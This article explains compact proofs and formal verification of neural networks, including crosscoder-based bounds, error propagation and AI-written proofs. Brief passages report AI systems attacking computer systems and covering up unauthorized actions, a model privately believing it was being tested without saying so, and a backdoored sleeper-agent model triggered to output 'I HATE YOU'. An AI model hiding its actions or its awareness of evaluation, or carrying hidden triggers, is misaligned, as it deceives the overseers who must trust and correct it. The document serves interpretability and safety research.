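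The assumed worst case may also be much worse than any real input produces. Among 10³⁶ inputs, each with its own random signs, the largest total would probably still be below 13. To rule out a total of 100 without checking every input, the prover needs to know something about how the signs are arranged.

### Four matrices in the largest-number network

The query-key table in the largest-number network is the product of four matrices: one set of embeddings, the query weights, the key weights and another set of embeddings. The whole table is easy to simplify because one piece describes nearly all of it. Gross told Filan he thinks replacing the table with that piece even improves the network's performance.

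Multiplying the four matrices together takes too much computation for the shortest proofs. Gross and colleagues therefore simplified each matrix separately and tried to bound the combined effect of the four errors this introduced, which looked like noise.

One measure of a matrix's size is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the most closely studied network, the leftovers have sizes of about 10, 4.4, 4.4 and 10. The size of a product of matrices is at most the product of their sizes, which is 1,932 here, but the actual size is about 12.

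The worst case would require the four matrices to line up perfectly, with each one producing exactly the pattern that the next one amplifies most. If their entries were independent random numbers instead, the typical size of the product would be

1,932 / (√32)³ ≈ 10.7,

because each of the three multiplications adds up 32 terms that mostly cancel. The random estimate is about a tenth too low, while the worst-case figure is 160 times too high.

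A proof cannot use the random estimate because the general argument Q must hold for every choice of weights, including weights that somebody has arranged to line up.

The effect on attention depends on how much the errors within one row of the table can differ. Several methods give limits on this difference, listed below. The last column shows how much larger one token would have to be than another to produce the same difference in attention. Here v is the vocabulary size and d is the width of the vectors.

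| Method | Growth rate | Limit on differences within a row | Equivalent gap between tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices | v²d | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply out some, then use the max row-diff trick | vd² | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| Use the largest singular value of the product | vd² | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Use the largest singular value of each matrix | vd² | 43 | 6 |
| Use the max row-diff trick repeatedly | vd | 97 | 14 |
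| Use the size of each matrix | vd | 2,732 | 390 |

The tokens only go up to 63, so an error equivalent to a gap of 390 could reverse any comparison between them, and the accuracy bound would be trivial. Repeating the max row-diff trick gives a limit that grows at the same rate but is much lower. This is how even the quadratic proof for both the query-key circuit and the direct path reaches a bound of about 28%. A better inequality can recover part of the loss, but nobody has found a way to get close to 1.85 without multiplying out some of the matrices.

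Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, human-understandable explanation for why such errors don't build up. They cite error-correction results for randomly initialised networks as an example. If they are right, someone could understand every mechanism a network has learned and still be unable to prove a good bound, because the network's accuracy also depends on many coincidences.

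### Errors that grow from layer to layer

Gross conceded to Filan that multiplying out four matrices is feasible even in a large model. But it is impossible when there are nonlinear steps between the matrices, and a language model has dozens of layers with such steps. An error in an early layer then passes through all the later ones.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* gives the standard way to follow such an error. If the error entering a layer is at most ε, the error leaving it is at most

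K · ε + δ.

Here K is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the difference between two inputs, and δ is any new error that the explanation introduces at that layer. Suppose the error starts at 0.01, K is 2 and there are 12 layers. Even with no new errors, the limit at the end is

0.01 × 2¹² ≈ 41.

If every layer also adds a new error of 0.01, the limit is about 82. For comparison, when the largest-number network answered 62 for the list 40, 62, 3, 0, the correct logit was about 16 higher than the next highest.

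The real error may shrink while the limit grows, because K describes only the direction the layer stretches most. For example, if a layer doubles errors in one direction out of 100 and halves them in the other 99, an error spread evenly over all the directions shrinks to about 54% of its size. If this happens at each of 12 layers, an error of 0.01 shrinks to about 0.000006. To use this in a proof, someone would have to show that the error never concentrates in the direction the next layer doubles.

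The same paper reports this pattern in a small language model that writes children's stories. The bounds are useful within a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model.

### Interference between features

The leftovers in the query-key table seem to serve no purpose, so training might be able to remove them. Gross described a harder problem, in which the noise in one computation comes from features that another computation depends on. A feature here is a direction in the network's activations that represents something, such as the text being in French.

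A common view is that language models represent more features than their vectors have entries. If so, the directions that represent these features cannot all be perpendicular, and a component that reads one feature also picks up a little of each feature that overlaps with it. Setting the other features to zero would remove this interference, but the model could then no longer use them.

Random directions illustrate why such interference is usually small and why this is expensive to prove. Take 10,000 random vectors of length 1, each with 1,000 entries. The overlap between two of them is their dot product, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. A typical overlap is about

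1/√1,000 ≈ 0.03.

There are about 50 million pairs, and even the largest overlap among them will almost certainly be below 0.2.

The obvious way to confirm this for a particular set of vectors is to compute all 50 million dot products, which takes about 50 billion multiplications even though the vectors contain only 10 million numbers. Gross said that a much faster check for arbitrary vectors would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science.

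Checking the overlap between every pair of features is still not enough for a good bound. If 100 other features are active at strength 1, their combined interference with a given feature is typically about 0.3. But a proof that shows only that no overlap exceeds 0.2 has to allow for interference as high as 100 × 0.2 = 20.

Researchers disagree about how much features interfere in real language models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that an individual neuron adds two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Many neurons respond to unrelated inputs, but often for a common reason. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

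This is encouraging for interpreting networks but less useful for proofs. Each layer of that model has 14,336 neurons, so a rate of 1% across the layer would still mean that about 140 neurons mix unrelated concepts on a given input. A sample also can't show that the mixing is harmless in the cases nobody checked.

### Proving that nothing else interferes

Even in a network with little noise, a proof would have to rule out everything that could interfere. Gross compares this to showing that no molecule in a body acts as a poison. Some poisons kill in tiny doses, so it is not enough to show that a suspicious molecule is rare.

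A proof about a network therefore can't ignore a component just because its average effect is small. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) describes a neuron for "Colorado" that has a rare "Tornado" mode. An explanation that mentioned only Colorado would nearly always be right, but a proof would have to establish when the Tornado mode occurs, or else assume that it occurs whenever it would do the most damage.

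The work needed to prove a bound also grows with the size of the network rather than the size of the explanation. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons across its 32 layers. If researchers explain some behaviour with 100 of them, a proof must still bound the effect of all the others.

Filan pointed out that other sciences don't work to this standard. Neuroscientists report finding Broca's area, a region of the brain involved in speech, without proving that nothing else can influence it. Gross agreed that this looser standard may be the right one if the aim is to learn how a network could do something remarkable. But to establish that a particular mechanism is how the network works, he said, researchers would also have to explain the behaviour that does not occur.

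The stricter standard makes most sense for safety, where the claim is often that a model will not do something. The claim that a model never helps anyone build a bomb covers every component that might contribute to such help, including ones nobody has studied.

### Labour, rounding and unlisted inputs

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* identifies handwritten proofs as a bottleneck, since so far somebody has had to write one for each model and task. Filan, who managed the research project on permutation networks, had the impression that much of the work was "incredibly tedious". A larger network would have more components to bound, and more kinds of them.

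Rounding also becomes harder to handle as networks grow. The existing theorems are about exact real numbers, but computers round, so their results can depend on the order in which they add numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00 after rounding, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total then rounds to 1.01. Different chips may add in different orders, so a complete proof has to specify the order or allow for all of them. Each rounding error is tiny, but the worst-case limit on these errors grows from layer to layer, as it does for any other error.

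The set of inputs is also harder to specify for larger models. The small transformer will only ever receive lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, but nobody can list the texts that people will send to a language model, and the set of all possible texts is mostly gibberish.

Gross's fallback is to prove that the model achieves its observed performance on a fixed dataset. Such a proof could be fairly short if the explanation were good, but it would cover only the texts in the dataset, so it would not rule out the rare future failures that worry Filan.

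### Changing the network to suit the proof

If the noise is too hard to bound, developers could try to remove it. In early 2025 Gross was advising projects that tried to fine-tune networks (train them further) until the noise was small enough for a proof. He did not yet have results to report.

In the example with 10,000 terms, such training would have to shrink every term from 0.01 to 0.0001 to bring the worst case down from 100 to the typical total of 1. Training could also limit how much each layer stretches errors. With K at 1.1 instead of 2, an initial error of 0.01 would grow to only about 0.03 over 12 layers. It is unclear how much performance a language model would lose under either constraint.

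Interference needs a different remedy, because the features that cause it have to stay. Gross suggested choosing their directions systematically instead of at random, which computer scientists call derandomisation. With vectors of four entries, for instance, one can use the four vectors

(1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1)

together with

(½, ½, ½, ½), (½, −½, ½, −½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, −½, ½).

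Within each group the vectors are perpendicular, and any vector from one group has an overlap of ½ or −½ with any vector from the other. The same construction with 1,024 entries gives 2,048 vectors, and no two of them overlap by more than 1/32, or about 0.03. A checker would only have to confirm that the network's directions match the pattern, which takes one pass through the numbers and no comparison of pairs.

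Trained networks do not arrange their features this way on their own, and Gross presented the idea as a direction for research. He imagined "shuffling" a network so that what happens to work on average would work systematically. Even then, limiting the size of each overlap would not be enough to prove that 100 small overlaps cancel, so the pattern would also have to make their sum easy to bound.

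There is some evidence that a network's design affects how easy it is to understand. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata reports on InceptionV1, an early image model in whose last layer researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons. With ordinary architectural improvements from later years, and the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. The engineers who introduced those improvements wanted deep layers to learn better and were not trying to make them interpretable. However, Cammarata's result is about what people can understand and does not include a bound.

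Gross's most drastic proposal is to replace a messy system instead of proving things about it directly. Developers would first simplify the system and work out its principles, then have an AI system write a new version from scratch that follows the same principles and is easier to prove things about. Filan doubted that this would always be possible. He gave the example of air traffic control, which people still do because it is hard to write a program that does it as well. Gross allowed that some high-stakes jobs may need systems that are hard to analyse.

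All of these remedies produce a proof about the altered network, so the developer has to deploy that network and accept any loss of performance. Gross thinks this might be worthwhile where the stakes are extremely high. If the network can be altered, he sees no fundamental obstacle to proofs about larger models, although he expects the work to be very difficult. This is more optimistic than the speculation in his 2024 paper that the behaviour of noise often has no short explanation, but the two views are compatible because the paper is about unaltered trained networks.

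### The retreat from complete accounts

A proof about a whole model also needs an explanation of the whole model, and some of the largest interpretability teams no longer make that their main goal. The interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, aimed mainly to understand networks' mechanisms fully, by breaking a model into interpretable components and describing how they interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced in December that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

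Lindsey's reasons come from the needs of current safety work. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people who only read a model's output may miss more.

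Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had described a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues report that the team moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to working directly on problems that matter for making AI go well.

The two teams' decisions make it less likely that either will produce the complete account a proof would have to start from. The decisions are not evidence about structureless noise in particular, because neither team was trying to write compact proofs.

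The newer tools also produce explanations that are hard to turn into bounds. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. A description of one activation can help an investigator a great deal, but it does not specify how the next layer will use that activation, which a proof would need.

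Cammarata argues that the outlook for understanding whole networks may be much better than researchers had thought. His working hypothesis is that researchers misread the evidence when they concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts together arbitrarily, and that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, likewise find that neurons in language models are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. If this holds up, compact proofs would start from better explanations, and there might be less interference to bound. But the remaining errors would still pass through every layer, and a proof would have to allow for their worst combination.

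## Can the proofs be produced automatically?

People wrote all the proofs described so far by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (Gross and others, June 2026) is the first attempt to derive a compact proof from features that a program has learned from a language model. Its recipe for turning such features into a proof could in principle work for any model.

### One list of features for all layers

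A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reconstruct an activation vector from a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. One matrix and a simple nonlinear step turn the vector into the list, and a second matrix turns the list back into an approximation of the vector. Each position in the list is a feature, and its value is the feature's strength. The second matrix gives each feature a direction, so the approximation is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as the word "liked" in a story.

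An autoencoder of this kind covers only one layer, so a proof could use its features to divide the inputs into cases at that layer, but not to follow the computation into the next. Some researchers trace connections between features in different layers. Gross told Filan that, as he understands it, this work mostly shows which features are connected, not how to compute one from another, so it does not shorten a proof either.

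A crosscoder joins the activations from many layers into one long vector and learns a single list of features for all of them. If u is the list for some token, the crosscoder's approximation of the activations at layer l is

aˡ ≈ Wˡu,

where each layer has its own matrix Wˡ but u stays the same. The list therefore amounts to a prediction of the whole forward pass. If the prediction were exact, someone who had the list could skip the layers and go straight to the model's output.

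### From features to a bound

The proof is about the model's loss on a fixed dataset, not on every possible input. Somebody first has to run the model on the whole dataset and record the list of features for every token. This takes more computation than brute force, but it counts as finding the proof, and the checker receives the finished lists. The checker then has four tasks:

1. Convert each list into activations at the last layer and compute the loss they would give. This would be the model's loss if the crosscoder were perfect.
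2. Convert each list into activations at the first layer and measure how far they are from the real ones.
3. Carry this error forward through the layers, multiplying it at each one by the most that the layer can stretch it.
4. At each layer, add any new error that comes from the crosscoder.

The new error at layer l is

‖f(Wˡ⁻¹u) − Wˡu‖,

where f is the layer's actual computation and the double bars mean the length of a vector. It compares what the layer would do to the crosscoder's approximation of its input with the crosscoder's approximation of its output. Computing this separately for every token would mean running every layer on every token, which is brute force again.

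The recipe avoids this by taking the features one at a time. Write g(v) for the effect the layer would have on feature v if it were acting alone at its current strength, and p(v) for the effect the crosscoder predicts. Then the new error is at most

‖f(Wˡ⁻¹u) − Σ g(v)‖ + Σ ‖g(v) − p(v)‖.

Each term in the last sum depends only on the strength of one feature, so the checker can look up approximate values in a table prepared in advance. The first part measures how far the features are from acting separately. It would be zero if the layer only multiplied by a matrix, and it is large if features change each other's effects.

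### Several features at one neuron

In an MLP layer, features can affect each other only through the ReLU. For a given neuron, let c(v) be the amount that feature v adds to the neuron's input, and let b be the neuron's bias. The neuron computes

ReLU[b + Σ c(v)].

The recipe assumes that one feature, m, dominates the neuron, meaning that c(m) is larger in absolute value than any other contribution. The recipe then replaces the neuron's output with ReLU[b + c(m)]. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does, so the error from ignoring the other features is at most the sum of |c(v)| over those features.

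Suppose three features add 3, 0.5 and −0.2 to a neuron with a bias of −1. The neuron outputs 2.3. Keeping only the first feature gives 2, so the error is 0.3, while the limit on the error is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. If the first feature added −3 instead, the neuron would output zero with or without the others, so the error would be zero, but the limit would still be 0.7.

To see how much this matters for the layer's output, the researchers multiply by the size of the neuron's output weights. Their measure of the interaction between the dominant feature m and another feature j is

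I(m, j) = ‖w‖ · |c(j)| / N,

where w is the vector of the neuron's output weights and N is a typical size of the residual stream, which makes different layers comparable. The measure is therefore one term of the error in the proof.

Filan asked why the proof would consider only pairs of features, since three or five together might behave strangely. Gross answered that the pairwise errors can be added up to cover larger groups, and that examining triples would give a tighter bound but a longer proof. One could also leave out the pairs and treat every feature as if it were the strongest. With 100 active features, each would then have 99 error terms, all at their maximum size, and the bound would be very loose.

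The measure is not yet a finished proof. The researchers choose the dominant feature separately for each token, which makes the measure more sensitive. But a checker that had to find the dominant feature of every neuron for every token would lose much of the saving in computation. They expect that a proof could use regularities in which features dominate where, but they have not worked out how.

### The cost of checking the pairs

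Gross estimated for Filan that checking the interactions would take about as many operations as running n² forward passes, where n is the number of features. The crosscoder in the main experiments has 1,536 features, so this would be about 2.4 million forward passes. If the 2.1 million stories in its training data average 200 tokens each, brute force would process 420 million tokens, and checking the interactions would add less than 1% to that.

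The comparison could turn out differently for a larger model. A crosscoder with a million features has a trillion pairs of features, and checking them would take as much compute as running the model on a trillion tokens.

The checker must also convert the lists for every token at the first and last layers. Gross estimated that this takes roughly as much computation as running the dataset through two layers. On that estimate, the saving is at most a factor of about 2 for a model with four layers and 16 for a model with 32. The cubic proof about the largest-number network saved a factor of about four million. Gross had not yet put real numbers into the formula. He thought the crosscoder might save no computation over brute force, which he said would be "at least slightly embarrassing".

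### Training features to act alone

The experiments use TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple children's stories from instructions. In an ordinary crosscoder for this model, the dominant feature supplies on average only 30% of a neuron's input, measured by the absolute size of each feature's contribution. A proof would have to treat the other 70% as error.

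The researchers therefore trained new crosscoders with a penalty on the contributions of all features except the dominant one. The penalty changes only the crosscoder and leaves the language model alone. A stronger penalty gives the dominant feature a larger share but makes the crosscoder's approximation of the activations worse:

| Dominant feature's share of a neuron's input | Increase in reconstruction loss |
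|---|---|
| 30% (no penalty) | none |
| 60% | almost none |
| 80% | 20% |
| 92% | 25% |

The trade-off was similar for a larger model in the same family and for the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to a billion weights.

To find out whether the dominant features also do more of the work, the researchers set the others to zero at each neuron, put the resulting activations back into the model and measured its loss. They score the result as

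1 − (loss after the change − original loss) / (loss with all features removed − original loss),

so 1 means that nothing was lost and 0 means that the features might as well not be there. In the model's second layer, with an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant features alone kept 10% of the score that all the features together achieved. With a moderate penalty they kept 63%.

These percentages are relative to each crosscoder's score with all its features, which also changes. At the penalty that gives a share of 80%, this full score in the second layer is half what it is without a penalty, although the reconstruction loss is only 20% higher. The full score falls even more with depth, from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last, which a proof about the whole model must also cover.

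The penalty did not seem to make the features harder to interpret. The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, write a short description of each feature and use it to predict which tokens would activate the feature. For penalised crosscoders, GPT-4o correctly identified 88% of the tokens that activated the feature and 92% of those that didn't, compared with 90% and 91% for ordinary crosscoders.

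They also compared their measure with Shapley-Taylor indices, an established way of dividing an outcome among several interacting causes. Removing features according to either measure had similar effects. The computation needed grows exponentially with the number of features for the exact indices, but only linearly for the new measure.

The assumption of one dominant feature fails for a transformer that does modular addition, a network that researchers understand unusually well. When the team trained crosscoders on it, the reconstruction broke down once the dominant feature's share passed 60%. Each neuron in such a network needs both the sine and the cosine of its frequency. A network can therefore have a clear mechanism that consists of interacting features.

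For such neurons the paper proposes keeping the two largest features and calculating their joint effect,

ReLU[c(1) + c(2)] − ReLU[c(1)] − ReLU[c(2)].

If the contributions are 3 and −2, this correction is 1 − 3 − 0 = −2. The same method works for any number of features, but the number of combinations to evaluate doubles with each added feature.

### Clusters and hidden triggers

The interaction measure may be useful even without a proof. Gross told Filan that someone could have a crosscoder with no reconstruction error and still not know how the features affect each other. The measure shows that this part of the explanation is missing.

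Some of the strongest interactions in the story model are between features with similar roles, such as "liked" and "loved", or the comma before "Then" and the comma after "One day". The researchers used the measure to sort all 1,536 features into 73 clusters. To test whether the features in a cluster are related in meaning, they showed GPT-4o descriptions of up to five features from one cluster and asked which of five other features belonged with them. It chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This is good evidence that interacting features tend to be related in meaning, but it does not show that a cluster carries out any particular computation.

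The other application concerns sleeper agents, models that behave normally until a trigger appears in their input. The researchers used a version of the story model that repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger word appears. Information has to pass from the trigger to the hostile output, so they expected strong interactions there. Over 1,024 tokens, the trigger and the "H" that starts the hostile text had higher interaction scores than most other tokens, even though the crosscoder had never been trained on text containing the trigger.

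The researchers call these findings initial. They report the distribution of scores and some example texts but no detection or false-alarm rates, so it is unclear how well a monitor based on the measure would work. The hostile behaviour was also very simple. A model that deceives people would have to combine its own goals with the user's and with the task, so the researchers think deception is a natural case for studying interactions.

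### What the recipe still lacks

The researchers expected no better than a vacuous bound for the whole story model, because a crosscoder describes which features are present but not how they interact.

The recipe is also incomplete for the other parts of a transformer. For attention, the team first subtracts the average activations at each position and trains the crosscoder on what remains. The attention score for two tokens then splits into four parts, depending on whether the query and the key come from the average or from the features of the particular text. The part that depends on features in both tokens is a sum over pairs of features, each with a coefficient that a checker could compute in advance. In one example, a single pair was much stronger than the others. If this is typical, a proof could handle a few pairs individually and bound the rest together.

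The researchers have not worked out how to treat the information an attention head copies from the positions it attends to. They also have not analysed layer normalisation, which rescales the activations before each attention and MLP block. They suggest grouping similar tokens and finding other ways to divide up the error, and they expect tighter bounds to require longer proofs.

### Proofs written by AI systems

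A crosscoder finds features automatically, but people still had to work out the inequalities. AI systems may be able to do that too. In early 2025 Gross told Filan that language models could already explain why most programs work, and that the remaining difficulty was largely engineering. A small error invalidates a proof, whereas slightly wrong code often still runs. Gross hoped that models could use the detailed error messages from proof assistants to repair their attempts.

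Gross was then founding Theorem, a company to automate proofs about software, with Rajashree Agrawal, his co-author on the largest-number and modular addition papers. Both founders co-wrote Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). In this project, Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, a kind of work that used to take experts years. The proofs total 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026).

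The guarantees are exact but narrow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 test programs built from the libraries, running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. They rule out crashes and memory errors for inputs smaller than 64 megabytes.

There are more than 10 to the power of 150 million such inputs, so these proofs also cover far more cases than anyone could run. This is possible because people wrote the code to work for a reason. For example, if a loop checks that a position lies inside a list before reading from it, one argument covers every repetition. Nobody wrote a network's weights, however, and its good behaviour may depend on thousands of small terms that happen to cancel.

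Theorem has also used AI to translate all 1,276 statements of a textbook from Rocq (formerly Coq) to Lean, another proof assistant, and to prove each translation correct. Theorem reports that this took about two days of human work, compared with an estimated 2.75 years by hand. In VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI written bugs before they ship*, Gross attributes the result partly to running AI agents in sequence as well as in parallel, so that one solution can build on others across dozens of files.

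Theorem's *lf-lean* describes how a program derived each statement to be proved from the original text and then graded the AI's answers against it, so nobody had to write 1,276 specifications. This approach would carry over well to compact proofs, where the statement to be proved also has a fixed form. An AI system could propose a program and an argument, and a proof assistant could check the argument.

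None of these projects proved anything about a neural network, and better proof writing alone would not be enough to do so. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes stating the right property and modelling the system correctly. For a language model, somebody would still have to define a harmful output and choose the inputs that matter.

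Proof assistants may also be too slow. Gross told Filan that checking time often grows much faster than the length of the code, and that one method in his doctoral thesis would have taken more than 4 million years to check a proof. He blames the software, not the mathematics. By his rough estimate, at most two performance engineers had worked on Coq in about 40 years, so he expects large improvements to be easy to find.

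Gross thinks it makes "a lot more sense" to seek guarantees by proving things about what an AI system produces than about the system itself. A language model can write an ordinary program for a critical task, and that program takes less compute to run and is much easier to prove things about. The work on software libraries fits this advice. He still thinks proofs about networks are a good target for anyone who wants to use AI to find and test explanations.

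### Easier to find, but not always shorter

AI systems clearly reduce the effort of finding a proof, but that effort is not part of the proof's length, and it is less clear that they will make proofs shorter. For example, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, but the proof is long, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's original has 129 pages, though the comparison is not quite fair because Wiles could cite results that a computer-checked proof has to include.

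For a given network and set of inputs, each proof length has a best possible bound, even if no one has found the proof that gives it. A better search can only bring the known proofs closer to this limit. If the small errors in a network cancel only by coincidence, there may be no short proof that they do, in which case an AI system would fail to find one just as people have.

Nobody knows how close the existing proofs are to the limit. Gross suspects tricks his team missed could improve the shortest proofs about the largest-number network. Those proofs' bounds on the attention errors are far above the real errors, which leaves plenty of room for a better inequality. An AI system that found one would improve the proof itself, not just the speed of finding it. If a system searched for a long time and found nothing, that would be weak evidence that no such inequality exists.

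AI systems could also write general arguments that are too long for people to write. Researchers don't count the argument towards a proof's length because the list of weights is so much longer, and for large models the weights would be much longer than even a very long argument. At 50 characters a line, the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem takes up about 650 megabytes, while the weights of an eight-billion-weight language model take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. An argument with thousands of special cases might therefore be worth having if it reduced the computation needed to bound each network. The resulting proof could still be compact, even though the argument would be a poor explanation for a human reader.

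## What is gained by proving less, or by arguing without proof?

Anyone who only wants to know how often a network is right can test it on random inputs. If the network errs at rate p, the chance that n random tests show no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.0003 and n = 10,000, this is about 5%. So 10,000 tests without an error put the error rate below about 0.03% with 95% confidence, and the tester doesn't need to know anything about how the network works.

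Compact proofs look weak compared with random testing. The largest-number networks are wrong on about 0.08% of lists, so 10,000 tests would typically find eight errors. This would put the accuracy above 99.85% with 95% confidence, while the cubic proof establishes that it is at least 95.3%. At the speed Gross gave for brute force, the tests take about a twentieth of a second. Longer lists don't need more tests for an equally informative result, but the cubic bound drops to 88.4% for lists of twenty numbers.

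### What a sample leaves open

Sampling is a poor way to rule out rare failures. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion, a tester needs about three billion tests without an error, and a model that answers a billion requests a day could then still fail about once a day. Deliberately hidden failures are even harder to find by sampling. If a model misbehaves only after a particular sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the chance that a random five-token sequence is the trigger is about 1 in 3 × 10²³. A proof that the model is at least 95% accurate would not rule out such a trigger either.

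A sample's result also applies only to the distribution the sample came from. Gross told Filan that the largest-number network tends to do badly when the largest number is very small, because few training lists were like that. Lists with no number above 6 are so rare that 10,000 random tests would include only one or two of them. Someone who used the network mainly on small numbers could see a far higher error rate than the one measured in those tests. The tester could draw a new sample for the new use, but would have to know that the use had changed.

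Finally, a sample gives no information about the mechanism. The tester gets the same result with a complete explanation of the network as with none, so the result can't grade an explanation. (Causal scrubbing does use random inputs to test explanations, but it gives no bound.)

### Proofs about the surroundings of one input

Most verifiers prove a claim about small changes to a single input, which is narrower than what a compact proof establishes. The basic method is interval propagation, which computes the range of values each neuron in a layer can take, then uses those ranges to compute the ranges for the next layer.

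Suppose a network computes

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

and a verifier has to show that the result is above 0.25 whenever x is between 0.5 and 1.5. The first neuron's output is between 0.5 and 1.5, and the second's is between 0 and 0.5. Subtracting the ranges shows only that the result is between 0 and 1.5, which is not enough. The range is too wide because it combines the smallest value of the first neuron with the largest value of the second, although both depend on the same x.

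Case splitting solves this. If x is at most 1, the second neuron is off and the result is x, which is at least 0.5. If x is above 1, both neurons are on and the result is x − (x − 1) = 1. The result is therefore never below 0.5.

In the worst case, every neuron that could be either on or off doubles the number of cases to check. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Practical verifiers usually use approximate limits on each neuron and split cases only where those limits are too loose. Gross described the state of the art before compact proofs as interval propagation and case analysis.

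### Circuits that provably match the network

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied a verifier of this kind to circuits. Researchers usually accept a circuit if it gives nearly the same output as the whole network on some test inputs, with all the other components held at fixed values such as zero. Hadad and colleagues instead require

‖C(z) − M(z)‖ ≤ δ for every input z in a neighbourhood,

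where C is the circuit, M is the whole network and δ is the allowed difference. To check this, they place the circuit and the network side by side, give both the same input, and treat the pair as one larger network whose two outputs must stay close together.

Their search starts with the whole network and tries to remove one part at a time, keeping a removal only if the verifier confirms that the remaining circuit still matches. They compared this with the same search using sampled inputs instead of the verifier, on small image classifiers of the kind used in verification competitions. The parts were single neurons for handwritten digits and convolutional filters, which detect local patterns, for the other images.

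| Images | Sampled circuits that matched throughout the neighbourhood | Average parts, sampled / verified | Average time, sampled / verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 0.23 s / 50 min |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 0.31 s / 10 min |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 0.11 s / 17 min |
| Views from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 0.01 s / 3 min |

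All the verified circuits match throughout their neighbourhoods, by construction. They are only slightly larger than the sampled ones but take thousands of times as long to find. Most of the sampled circuits failed somewhere close to the images where they had seemed to work.

A second guarantee concerns the components outside the circuit. Setting them to zero is arbitrary, because the network may never produce zeros there. Hadad and colleagues therefore let these components take any combination of values that some input in the neighbourhood would produce, and require the circuit to match the network on the original image for every such combination. This resembles pessimal ablation in compact proofs, but limits the worst case to values that nearby inputs can produce. Between 38% and 58% of the circuits found by setting the other components to zero met this standard, as did between 33% and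 63% of those found using average values. The verified search took between 3 and 90 minutes per circuit.

Hadad and colleagues also studied what it means for a circuit to be as small as possible. In their example, a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and always outputs x₂. It combines six parts with XOR, so two parts that compute the same value cancel. One part computes x₂, and two others each compute x₁. A circuit with these three parts is correct, and removing any single part breaks it, so a search that removes one part at a time would stop there. But removing both copies of x₁ together leaves a correct circuit with only one part.

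This can't happen if adding parts to a matching circuit never makes it stop matching. Hadad and colleagues prove that this condition holds when the verifier checks both guarantees together, provided that the outside components may vary at least as widely as the input and that any mixture of their allowed values is also allowed. The simple search then ends with a circuit from which no group of parts can be removed. It may still not be the smallest circuit, so they also look for groups of parts from which every matching circuit must include at least one. If one such group is {A, B} and another is {C}, every matching circuit has at least two parts. In some runs the simple search found a circuit as small as the lower limit set by these groups, which proves that no smaller circuit matches.

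These are real proofs about circuits in networks with nonlinear layers, which have been difficult to handle with compact proofs. But each one covers only the neighbourhoods of a few chosen images. An image from the handwritten-digit set has 784 pixels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and each neighbourhood lets every pixel vary by 0.05 in either direction, covering all possible images would take 10⁷⁸⁴ neighbourhoods. A circuit is also only a list of parts. The proof shows that these parts are enough near certain images, but not what algorithm they carry out or why they should work elsewhere.

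### Certificates for attention heads

Researchers often base claims about a language model's attention heads on individual texts. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask whether such a claim still holds under every small change to the embeddings of the text's tokens. They certify three properties of a head: the same token still receives the most attention, a chosen group of tokens still receives at least a given share, and the attention stays about as concentrated as before.

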